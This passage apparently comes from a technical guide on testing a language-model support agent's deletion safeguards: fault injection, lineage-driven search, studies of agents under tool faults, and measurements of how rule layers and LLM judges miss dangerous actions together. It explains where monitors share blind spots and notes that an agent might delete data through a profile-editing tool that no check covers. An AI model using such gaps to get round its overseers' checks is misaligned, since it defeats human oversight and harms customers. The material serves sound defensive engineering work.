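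For each combination it leaves out, the team should record the exclusion rule it used and the longest time a fault could go unnoticed. If the team later replaces a daily configuration check with a monthly one, a combination it had reasonably excluded may need testing.

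## Injecting combined faults into a running pipeline

To carry out its test plan, the support agent's team has to make parts of the pipeline fail on purpose and see how the whole pipeline responds. Engineers call this fault injection and do it in a test copy of the system or on a small share of real traffic. It tests code that otherwise rarely runs, such as timeouts and fallbacks. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) cites an estimate that bad error handling causes up to 92% of critical failures. The paper is about chaos engineering, in which engineers state a hypothesis about a system's resilience and then test that hypothesis by injecting faults into the live system. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, for example, shuts down servers at random to check that the system starts new ones.

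### A procedure for the support agent

1. State the safe outcome that the pipeline should still reach, and when to check for it.
2. Choose the faults and the points at which to inject them.
3. Limit the damage the experiment can do.
4. Run the same requests without faults, as a control.
5. Inject the faults and confirm that each one took effect.
6. If the outcome is unsafe, reduce the combination to the faults it needs.

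The time of the check matters because some faults cause harm only after the system appears to have recovered. *FATE and DESTINI* (Gunawi, Do and colleagues, 2011) tested HDFS, a file system that keeps copies of data on several racks of servers. When a network fault cut off all racks but one, HDFS correctly put every copy on the remaining rack. It should have spread the copies out again once the network recovered, but it counted copies without checking their locations, so it left them there. A check at the end of the write found nothing wrong, and only a check after the system had settled revealed the bug. For the support agent, the safe outcome could be that no unauthorised deletion has gone through by the time the review queue is empty and all retries have finished.

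Faults are easiest to inject at the connections between stages. The team can withhold or delay the judge's verdict, or replace the customer record that the retriever returns. To limit damage, the team can use invented customers and a deletion tool that records each deletion without executing it. The test copy can be small at first because, according to Bieniusa's lecture slides *Programming Distributed Systems* (2019), almost all failures in distributed systems appear with three machines or fewer. Failures caused by load are an exception, and to test for them the team has to generate traffic or imitate its effects with delays.

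A control run, with no faults injected, shows which problems occur without them. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) used two controls, one without the injection tool and one with the tool connected but idle, to check that the tool itself did not affect the agents. A control also helps with diagnosis. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), language models were poor at identifying and locating injected faults from an agent's logs, but did better on some faults when they could compare the logs with those of a normal run.

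It is important to confirm that injected faults took effect, because runs without a fault can make a pipeline look more robust than it is. Iannillo and colleagues did 450 fault runs, but no fault fired in 55 of them, in 17 cases because an agent answered without calling any tool. Excluding all 55 raises the average loss in task score from 60% to 67%.

For step 6, suppose a run with an unauthorised proposal and five unusual settings ends in a deletion. The settings are double load, a long input, the previous model version, no verdict from the judge and a missing ownership rule. The team restores one setting at a time to its normal value and reruns the test. If the deletion still goes through, that setting was unnecessary and stays at its normal value. If the deletion stops, the team puts the unusual setting back. In this example, only the missing verdict and the missing rule remain after five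 reruns, while testing every subset would take 32 runs.

This gives one minimal combination even if the run contained several, provided that adding a fault never prevents the hazard. To look for others, the team can restore one member of that combination and start again from the remaining faults. With mocked answers, one rerun per setting is enough. If the reruns use the real model and the combination causes the hazard in only 30% of runs, the team needs nine safe reruns in a row to be 95% confident that restoring a setting made a difference.

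### Multiple failures in distributed systems

Gunawi and colleagues built FATE to inject failures wherever a program reads from or writes to a disk or network, and DESTINI to check the results against written rules. The injected failures include crashes, corrupted disks and network splits. At first FATE tried every combination of up to three failures it could find, over 40,000 in all, which took 80 hours. Many of these tests were redundant. In one set of 1,199 experiments, three bugs accounted for all 116 that failed.

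To avoid repeating similar tests, FATE first injects each failure alone and records which operations follow until the system settles. Suppose failures A and B are followed by recovery operation E, while C and D are followed by E and F. Injecting a second failure into every recovery operation would mean testing six pairs. FATE tests only three (A with E, C with E, and C with F), because it groups failures that are followed by the same operations and tests one from each group. It also skips repeating a pair on other machines that run identical code.

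| HDFS operation | Failures per run | Experiments, all combinations | Experiments, prioritised | Bugs found by each method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append | 2 | 1,199 | 112 | 3 |
| Append | 3 | 7,720 | 618 | 3 |
| Write | 2 | 524 | 49 | 2 |
| Write | 3 | 3,221 | 333 | 2 |

Testing time for these four sets fell from 26 hours to 2.5. The shorter search missed none of the bugs, though Gunawi and colleagues cannot prove that it never will. The support agent's team could use the same idea. If a late verdict, a missing verdict and a server error in the judge all lead to the same fallback, the team needs to combine only one of them with failures in that fallback.

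In these tests, adding a third failure revealed no new bugs, which fits the interaction rule. However, another bug in HDFS needed three different failures. A temporary error made the system stop writing to one of three disks, and the outdated disk became a latent fault. The system then crashed, and a corrupted timestamp made the old data look like the newest. On restart, HDFS loaded the old data and copied it over the good data on the other disks.

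The team reported 16 new bugs in HDFS and reproduced 51 old ones across three systems. Five of the bugs it found took several failures to trigger. HDFS's developers had reported only three problems of this kind in four years, mostly after they occurred in live use.

### Lineage-driven fault injection

Lineage-driven fault injection starts from a good outcome and works backward to the faults that could have prevented it. Peter Alvaro, Joshua Rosen and Joseph Hellerstein introduced it in *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (2015). A system that tolerates faults has several ways to reach a good outcome, so only a set of faults that breaks all of them can cause a failure. The search takes five steps:

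1. Run the system without faults and record every path that produced the good outcome, including the data and computations it used.
2. For each path, list the faults that would break it.
3. Find the smallest sets of faults that break every recorded path.
4. Inject one of these sets.
5. If the outcome is bad, report a bug. If it is still good, the system has used an unrecorded path, so add that path and return to step 3.

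Suppose a customer tries to close a partner's account. The team replaces the language model's output with a fixed proposal to delete the account, so every run starts with the same unauthorised request. The good outcome is a logged refusal. An intact account would be weaker evidence, because a crash in the deletion tool would also leave it intact. There are three possible faults: the rule check skips its ownership rule (R), the judge returns no verdict (U), and the case expires before the reviewer sees it (V).

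| Run | Faults injected | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The rule check refuses | Inject R, which breaks the only known path |
| 2 | R | The judge rejects the deletion | Inject R and U |
| 3 | R, U | The pipeline counts the missing verdict as approval and deletes the account | Fix the setting so that cases without a verdict go to the reviewer, then repeat |
| 4 | R, U | The reviewer refuses | Inject R, U and V |
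| 5 | R, U, V | The queue refuses the expired case | Look for a fault that would break this path too |

The search finds the missing-verdict setting in its third run. A pipeline with 20 possible faults would have 1,350 sets of one to three faults, but this search would still need only the four injections in the table, because it skips faults in stages that had no part in the refusal.

Test mode (C), which turns off enforcement by both the rule check and the judge, would break all these paths at once. For the first three paths, the condition for breaking every path is

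(R + C)·(U + C)·(V + C) = C + R·U·V

The smallest sets, {C} and {R, U, V}, correspond to minimal cut sets but come from recorded runs instead of a worksheet. The search would try C right after the first run if the logs show which settings each check used. If the logs show only which stages ran, C never enters the formula.

The original prototype, Molly, simulates programs written in a research language. If it finds no failure within the limits set by the user, it certifies the program for those limits and inputs only. *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues, 2016) reports that the method found bugs in classic protocols and in the messaging system Kafka with orders of magnitude fewer runs than random injection. The paper also describes a trial at Netflix, where engineers could neither rewrite the services in Molly's language nor replay a customer's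 request exactly.

The Netflix version used records of which services had answered each request instead of detailed data histories. It grouped requests that used the same services and treated each new request in a group as a replay. Servers sometimes reported success when the customer saw an error, so the researchers relied on reports from customers' devices. They counted a bug only if more than 75% of the requests in an experiment failed. They also counted a missing report as a failure, because some faults had disabled the reporting.

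The main test targeted "App Boot", the request that loads a customer's first list of videos. One experiment disabled the cache that normally supplies the list, but customers saw no error because other services rebuilt the list. The first record did not include this fallback because no request had needed it. From then on, the search disabled the cache only together with a service in the fallback.

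In preliminary results, the search covered App Boot in just under 200 experiments, compared with about 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations. It found 11 new critical failures that could prevent streaming, several of which needed a combination of faults. These failures are better evidence of the method's value than the number of experiments avoided, because nobody could run 2¹⁰⁰ experiments. A random search of similar length would be a fairer comparison, but the paper does not report one for App Boot.

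Later work has tried to speed up the search. According to *FastFI* (2026), methods of this type still rely on slow general-purpose solvers to find combinations of faults, and typically need a preset limit on the number of simultaneous faults. FastFI uses a solver built for the kind of formula these searches produce.

### Experiments on language-model agents

Several studies from 2026 inject faults into language-model agents, but few of them combine particular faults on purpose.

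Iannillo and colleagues tested tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside software. Their injector made small or large changes to a tool's output, returned the wrong data type or an error message, delayed the response, or sent no response. They based the proportion of each fault type on problem reports from 1,774 open-source projects. They ran 25 tasks with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks, for a total of 1,350 runs including controls. Faults reduced the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model did not keep a greater share of its normal score than the smaller one, though the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a modest difference in either direction.

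Fault runs averaged about four injected faults each, but the faults were drawn at random from a single mixture, about two thirds of which was persistent error messages. The experiment therefore measures the overall effect of unreliable tools and does not show which combinations of faults caused the damage.

*AgentCheck* (2026) applies one fault at a time. It tested 12 fault types on five agent configurations using Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, with ten cases for each fault. Agents passed an average of 8.6 to 10 cases when a tool failed to run properly, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when it returned bad data. Agents may cope better with visible errors because these give them a reason to try something else. This suggests that, for the support agent, combinations that start with the retriever returning the wrong record should take priority over those that start with an error message.

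AgentChaos, a tool by Gou Tan, Zhensu Sun and colleagues, injects faults together by altering the responses that agents receive from their models. Its developers tested 65 fault configurations on five agent systems and four models, and the share of tasks solved at the first attempt fell by up to 50 percentage points. Combined content faults caused up to 86.36% degradation, and persistent faults caused up to 62.39%.

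These maximum values do not show whether combined faults make each other worse. Suppose one fault halves the number of tasks solved, and another reduces it by 60%. If their effects were independent, the pipeline would still solve 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the original number, a loss of 80%. Only a larger loss would suggest that the faults make each other worse. Testing this requires four groups of runs: no fault, each fault alone, and both together.

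*ReliabilityBench* (2026) comes closer to testing a fault combined with an operating condition. It runs Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o with timeouts, rate limits and partial responses, singly and mixed, and combines these faults with different wordings of the task. But it runs each configuration only twice, so a failure that occurs in 20% of runs has a 64% chance of not appearing.

Other designs let faults coincide by chance. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects one of seven faults, including outdated context and contradictory evidence, with the same probability at every tool step. With a 20% chance per step, a five-step task has a 67% chance of at least one fault and a 26% chance of at least two. Any particular pair of faults is much rarer, so this design is better for comparing recovery methods than for finding a specific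 dangerous combination.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) combined faults with missing safeguards in a study of actions that an agent may have carried out without receiving confirmation. Suppose a customer with two accounts asks the support agent to close one. The tool deletes it, but the confirmation is lost, so the agent looks up the customer's account again and deletes the other one.

Xu saved 96 responses from two models, recorded as glm-5-3-flash and deepseek-v4-1-flash, and replayed them while injecting ten classes of fault. The trials compared a full set of safeguards with simpler versions, and a separate log recorded what happened in the target system. In 200 cases where a repeated request followed a crash, each simpler version repeated the action 117 times and the full version never did. Another version prevented repeats but did not check the target system after a crash,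 and it left all 100 relevant cases unresolved. Safeguards can therefore prevent a second deletion without telling the agent whether the first one happened.

The full version's throughput was about a seventh of the simplest version's. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it covers a single implementation. Because it used replayed responses, it also cannot show how a model would react to the faults.

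### What does not carry over to language models

Fault injection requires a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones, but a language model's task often has no single correct answer. In one run by Iannillo and colleagues, an agent computed unit conversions from memory instead of using the tool. A second language model, acting as a judge, gave the run 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. Whether this counts as a recovery depends on what the user needed. The researchers had the judge score each completed run five times because its ratings varied.

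The support agent's hazard is easier to check because the team can write test conversations in which it already knows whether the customer wants a deletion, then see whether the account database matches. The team would still need a person or a model to judge whether the agent's written reply was good enough.

Two runs with the same fault and outcome may not be equally informative. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that an agent may or may not later receive information that contradicts the injected error. Suppose that in two runs, the retriever returns the wrong customer's record and the agent proposes deleting that account. If the agent looked up the correct record in the first run but not the second, only the first shows that it ignored evidence of the mistake.

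Random outputs cause a more serious problem for lineage-driven search, which treats a path as either working or broken. Suppose the judge stops 98 of 100 unauthorised deletions when the rule check is off. A single run will probably end in a refusal, so the search records the judge as a working path and stops testing the rule-check fault on its own. The search then misses the 2% of cases that the judge fails to stop, and Netflix's 75% rule would also ignore them. The team should therefore keep the single fault on its list and measure how often the judge fails to stop the deletion. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses repeated runs for a similar reason, with 8 to 13 normal runs and 15 to 25 faulty ones for each task.

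Recorded paths are also a poor guide to what an agent will do in a new situation. Iannillo and colleagues found that after a tool failed, agents in one framework usually switched to another tool, while those in the other two more often stopped using tools. If the deletion tool is unavailable, the support agent might erase the customer's details with a profile-editing tool that neither the rule check nor the judge covers. Earlier records would not contain this route. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that marks injected faults on the same records as normal runs, which makes such routes easier to spot afterwards. The search still cannot choose faults to break a route that no run has taken.

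### Limits of testing on live users

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019), a summary of later work at Netflix, argues that a system of Netflix's size and complexity can be tested meaningfully only with real users. Alvaro and colleagues likewise think live tests may be the right choice even for a company with a good test copy of its system, because live tests show whether customers got what they wanted. They say each company must judge for itself how to balance better measurements against harm to customers. Netflix reduced the possible harm by injecting faults into individual requests instead of shutting down whole services.

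A customer whose video does not start can try again, but a deleted account may be gone for good. Live tests would also be slow to reveal this hazard. If the support agent proposes 10,000 deletions a day, 2 in 1,000 of them are unwanted, and the team injects faults into 1% of proposals, an unwanted proposal would enter the experiment only about once every five days. If the remaining safeguards failed to block it, a real customer would lose an account.

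The experiment can also contribute to a combined failure. If the team switches off the rule check for a few customers and the judge then fails for an unrelated reason, the team has removed the safeguard that would have stopped the deletion. It should not disable deletion safeguards on live requests. If customers' privacy terms allow it, the team can instead copy real requests, remove personal details, and send the copies to a test pipeline whose deletion tool cannot change any account. This test would use real customers' language, but it would not show how they respond when the agent asks a question.

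## Measuring whether safeguards fail together

Fault injection shows what a pipeline does after two safeguards miss the same case, but not how often this happens in normal use. The support agent's fault tree multiplied the rule check's miss rate by the judge's (0.01 × 0.01), which is correct only if their misses are independent.

### The joint miss rate

The joint miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that every safeguard in a set lets through. For two safeguards with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the multiplication assumption puts it at p₁p₂. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*, give the exact formula:

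joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two safeguards' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent, positive if they coincide more often than they would by chance, and negative if they coincide less often.

The lower the miss rates, the more a small correlation matters. Suppose the team gives the support agent a second judge, and each judge misses 2% of unauthorised deletions:

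| ρ | Joint miss rate | Compared with multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | the same |
| 0.1 | 0.24% | 6 times |
| 0.43 | 0.88% | 22 times |
| 1 | 2% | 50 times |

Even at 0.43, the second judge stops more than half of what the first lets through. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that correlation reduces the benefit of an extra safeguard but doesn't remove it. The team risks expecting a fiftyfold improvement and getting about a twofold one.

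The formula applies only when both safeguards receive the same input. If an input filter edits a message before it reaches the judge, the two safeguards receive different inputs. Correlations are also hard to compare between pairs of safeguards, because ρ can reach 1 only if both safeguards in a pair have the same miss rate. If one misses 1% of cases and the other 20%, ρ is about 0.2 even when the second misses every case that the first misses.

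### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often describe common causes with a single number, the beta factor. In its simplest form, β is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables the other component. For two identical components that each fail with probability p,

joint failure probability ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

In the fault tree with test mode, the rule check fails to stop a proposal with a probability of about 0.011, of which 0.001 comes from test mode, so β is about 9%. If the judge has the same figures, the formula gives 0.0010 + 0.0001 = 0.0011 for both failing together, about nine times the 0.00012 that multiplying the two failure probabilities would give. When p is small, the result is close to βp because independent failures add little.

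The beta factor suits causes like test mode, which an engineer can identify and switch off. It works less well when two judges misread the same unusual sentence, because there may be no single cause to remove.

### One rule layer and four judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured joint misses directly for safeguards much like the support agent's. The test set contained 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should be blocked. The five safeguards were a rule layer of 174 text patterns and four language-model judges: GPT-5.5 and three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Each safeguard could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review.

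| Pair | Separate miss rates | Predicted joint misses | Observed joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1%, or about 6 cases | 5.2%, or 29 cases |
| Rule layer and Opus judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4%, or about 8 cases | 1.3%, or 7 cases |

The first pair's correlation is about 0.43, and the second's is close to zero.

Yang converts these results into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. If n independent safeguards each miss a share g of cases, they all miss the same case with probability gⁿ. Solving for n gives

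n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For two safeguards, this is √(p₁p₂).

- For the two judges, g = 0.105 and n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 = 1.32.
- For the rule layer and the judge, g = √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119 and n = ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 = 2.06.

The two judges therefore provide about as much protection as one and a third independent layers. A value slightly above 2 means that the misses coincided a little less often than expected by chance, though with seven cases that could easily be luck. The lowest possible value is 1 only if the miss rates are equal. With miss rates of 1% and 20%, the value is 1.48 even if the misses overlap completely, so Yang reports the minimum beside each result. The minimum is 1.00 for the two judges and 1.06 for the rule layer and judge.

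The other pairs followed the same pattern. Any two of the four judges were worth 1.21 to 1.57 layers, while the rule layer combined with any one judge was worth 1.80 to 2.13. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Yang tested another judge, from DeepSeek, on two of the three sets of actions, and its pairs with the other judges were worth 1.31 to 1.43 layers.

A safeguard's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to the pipeline. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting reviews as misses, but they caught nothing that had got past any three of the four judges. The judges had already caught the easier cases the new rules covered. A team that wants to improve its rules should therefore test them on cases the rest of the pipeline misses.

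### How far these results go

Yang found no correlation between the rule layer's misses and the judges' misses but did not establish independence. The test plan required the odds ratio to lie between 0.5 and 2. This ratio compares the odds that a judge misses a case when the rule layer also misses it with the odds when the rule layer does not. None of the four pairs met the requirement, and for the rule layer and GPT-5.5 the 90% interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02. All four pairs passed a looser test, but Yang rejected that test because a pair of judges that clearly missed cases together also passed it.

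Even a correlation near zero may be too high for the support agent. Across all 560 dangerous cases, the correlation between the rule layer and one of the four main judges was 0.04 when reviews count as catches. With miss rates of 0.01 each, this correlation would raise the fault tree's figure for {A, R, J} from 0.0001 to about 0.0005 and lower test mode's share of the total risk from 83% to about 63%.

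A safeguard can miss cases independently of other safeguards and still be ineffective. On a separate set of actions involving cloud services and software infrastructure, which the rules did not target, the rule layer missed 46 of 87 dangerous cases (52.9%). It missed about 6% on the other two sets, but Yang had used one of those to tune the rules and had added rules after finding gaps with the other. On code snippets from an unrelated team, every safeguard missed most cases, and the misses of the rule layer and judges were slightly less than halfway from complete overlap to independence. This outside test is especially useful because Yang also developed the software that contains the rule layer.

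The results also depended on how Yang counted escalations. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous cases to review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if escalations counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses. Changing the definition reversed five conclusions, including whether GPT-5.5 was the most accurate judge. As a fourth judge, it seemed to catch 21 cases that the other three had missed, but 8 of these were only escalations. For the support agent, each escalation counts as about 0.8 of a catch, because its reviewers wrongly approve 20% of escalated cases in the fault tree.

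Two models served as the Opus judge, which belongs to both pairs in the table. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches of cases. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had answered. The switch affected 79% of the dangerous cases in the cloud and infrastructure set but only 32% in the set used for tuning the rules. When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions, the gap between the judge pairs and the rule-and-judge pairs remained, but some individual miss rates changed a great deal. For example, the Sonnet judge had missed 95 cases with the newer version but missed 21 with an older one. Logging the model version for every call would let a team notice such a switch and repeat its measurements.

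### Why hard cases make misses coincide

Two judges can miss the same cases even if they were developed independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that this can happen just because some cases are harder than others.

They imagined a large population of programmers writing programs for the same task. Let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on input x. Two programs chosen independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

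P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance. The first term is the multiplication rule, and the second is the excess caused by varying difficulty. The excess disappears only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Suppose half the cases are easy, and a typical check misses 1% of them, while it misses 20% of the other half. Its overall miss rate is 10.5%, so multiplication predicts that two separately built checks will jointly miss 1.1%. The correct figure is

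½ × 0.01² + ½ × 0.20² = 0.020, or 2.0%

The misses are independent within each half and correlated only when the halves are mixed, so a team that can tell hard cases from easy ones should measure and multiply miss rates within each group. The support agent's judge, for example, misses 0.5% of ordinary cases and 10.5% of hard ones, which make up 5% of the total. Two separately built judges with these rates would jointly miss about 0.06% of all cases, almost six times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their 1% averages.

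Difficulty alone could explain Yang's result for the two judges. Suppose a fifth of the cases were hard, about half of all possible judges missed each hard case, and no judge missed any others. Two judges chosen at random would then each miss roughly 10% of all cases, and both would miss about 5%. Yang's estimates of how much of the excess came from difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other safeguards supplied the difficulty scores and whether an escalation counted as a catch. The data cannot show whether the judges also share some specific flaw.

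Eckhardt and Lee were mainly interested in voting, where several programs run at once and the majority answer wins. They had no measurements of θ, so they tried plausible values. In one example, an average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input caused more than 10% of programs to fail. If the programs had failed independently, five would have been enough to bring the failure rate of the vote below one in a billion, but because some inputs were harder than others, it took seventeen.

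Voting can also increase errors. If 60% of possible judges misread a certain phrase, a majority of three gets it wrong about 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a single judge. Adding more judges raises the error rate further.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to programs built by different methods, for which different inputs may be hard. The probability that both programs fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities plus the covariance of their difficulty functions, θ₁ and θ₂. This covariance is negative if the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose one check misses 1% of one half of the cases and 20% of the other half, and a second check does the opposite. Each misses 10.5% overall, but they jointly miss only 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.2%.

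This is a good reason to pair a judge with a rule check instead of another judge, but the rules should test something the judge does poorly, such as checking whether an account number matches. A rule that looks for obviously dangerous words will mostly catch cases the judge would have caught anyway.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, which long predates language models, several teams write programs to the same specification and a vote decides the output. Engineers hoped that the teams would make different mistakes. The main objection was cost, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports renewed interest now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

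*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students working separately wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and it had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment.

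Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, and in two cases eight failed together. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 127 such cases. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

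About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. The specification did not cause either mistake. Programs from the two universities also shared faults, so a common teacher does not fully explain the overlap.

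Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one task and did not claim that N-version programming was useless. The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the students had little professional experience.

The experiment started a long dispute with Algirdas Avižienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections. The critics called the programming process casual and the testing inadequate, and argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own study of six programs, in which identical faults were rare. They also objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the failed programs produce similar wrong answers.

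Knight and Leveson replied that the six-program study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. Different faults can cause failures on the same input, and in their own experiment some programs failed together because of faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code. They also argued that a voting system can fail even when its failed programs disagree, because producing no answer is also a failure. They cited a NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of their critics had taken part. It used a development method close to the critics' and also found that failures were not independent.

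The reply is convincing on independence. The critics may still have been right that a better process reduces shared faults, but neither side had a controlled comparison that would show it. Voting was also worthwhile, according to Knight and Leveson's figures. An average program failed 7 times in 10,000, while an average group of three failed about 0.4 times, a roughly seventeenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed less than one-thirtieth as often as they did.

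*Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), also considers it untenable to assume that separate versions fail independently. It finds clear evidence that using separate versions improves reliability, but no agreement on how much. It also describes a cheaper approach, which is to run the same program again on a slightly changed input. With programs from the 1986 experiment, the chance that the second run also failed ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. The benefit of asking a judge the same question in different words may be equally unpredictable, so the team should measure it before relying on it.

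### Shared errors across language models

Language models have more in common than the students did, since they are often trained on overlapping text and companies copy one another's methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Such agreement was substantially more common between models that shared a developer or base architecture. It was also more common between more accurate models, so replacing two judges with more accurate ones could make their remaining mistakes more alike.

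This measure is useful for choosing models, but it does not give a joint miss rate. Two models could give the same answer whenever both are wrong, yet rarely both be wrong. And if two judges miss the same unauthorised deletion, it counts as a joint miss even if their reasons are unrelated.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured errors on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. The model figures probably overstate how similarly the models reason, because two forecasters who sensibly give an event a 70% chance both make the same large error if it does not happen. The same effect applies to human forecasters, so the comparison still suggests that the models are more alike, although people and models may not have faced equally unpredictable questions.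 Each request to the support agent has a definite answer, so a calculation for the support agent should not use these correlations directly, and Yang's figures come from a more similar task.

As Alotaibi and Ahmed show, measurements of how safeguards overlap also depend on who or what supplies the inputs.

### How many cases the team needs

Joint misses between good safeguards are rare, so even a large test finds few of them. These are the exact 95% intervals for three of Yang's results:

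| Safeguards | Joint misses in 560 cases | 95% interval for the joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus judges | 29 | 3.5% to 7.4% |
| Rule layer and Opus judge | 7 | 0.5% to 2.6% |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 0.04% to 1.3% |

The two judges clearly do not fail independently, since the data rule out the predicted joint failure rate of 1.1%. For the rule layer and the Opus judge, the data are consistent with the predicted 1.4% but also with a rate almost twice as high. The figure for all five safeguards could be several times too high or too low.

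Finding no joint misses is also weak evidence that they are rare, unless the test is large. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 cases without a failure, and a rate below 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000. Engineers completed a test of about 46,000 cases for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor.

In the fault tree, the rule check and the judge both miss 1 in 10,000 unauthorised proposals. If real traffic contains ten such proposals a day, collecting 46,000 would take more than twelve years. The team will have to write or generate most of them, and the result will apply only to the extent that these proposals resemble real ones.

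The team can reduce calls to the judge by first running the rule check, which takes little compute, on all 46,000 proposals. If the rule check misses 1% of them, the team needs to run the judge only on the 460 that got through. If the judge stops all 460, the team can be 99% confident that the judge misses fewer than 1% of the cases that get past the rule check. Testing the judge on a general sample would not show this, because the cases the rule check misses may be unusually hard.

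This approach becomes impractical for much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Engineers combine safeguards to reach failure rates too low to test directly. They can calculate the combined rate by multiplying the individual rates only if they know the safeguards are independent, and confirming that would take as many tests as measuring the combined rate directly.

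## Finding hazards when no component has failed

A pipeline can delete an account that its owner wants to keep even when every stage meets its specification. Teams usually define a miss by each safeguard's specification, so they would not count this deletion when measuring how often safeguards miss a case. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who led the development of STPA, argues that software accidents often happen without a component failing, and that listing component failures cannot reveal them.

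### Leveson's argument

In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) attributes most software-related accidents to flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes. He defines a failure as a departure from a component's specification, so a program that correctly carries out a bad specification has not failed and will not appear on a list of failures.

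*A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) describes an Airbus A320 whose thrust reversers, which help an aircraft stop, did not deploy until nine seconds after touchdown. To prevent deployment in flight, the software required a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The unusual landing did not meet these criteria at first, and the pilots could not override the software. The aircraft overran the runway, crashed and caught fire.

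Many accidents combine component failures with hazards from components that work as designed. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, which is an ordinary failure. But a lamp made the valve appear closed to the operators, and a gauge made the reactor appear to have enough water. According to Thomas, both instruments worked as designed.

Part of the disagreement is over the definition of "failure". If a component fails whenever it does not do what the whole system needs, then the A320's software failed. The practical problem is the same under either definition, because people who list failures in advance usually work from the specification, and here the specification was wrong.

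### The fault-tree reply

A fault tree can include any event, not only component failures. An analyst could put "the software does not recognise the landing" into a tree for runway overruns. The support agent's trees already contain events that are not failures, such as the planned removal of a workaround and a deletion tool that is working.

The reply is correct, but it assumes that someone has already thought of the event. Thomas points out that analysts think of causes from their own experience, and the tree only records the result. He found gaps in two published trees. One, for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, left out the possibility that the air traffic controller does not notice an alert. The other left out the possibility that air traffic control never checks the difference in speed between two aircraft. Both are ordinary human failures that would fit easily into a tree, so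 events can be hard to find even when a hazard does involve a failure.

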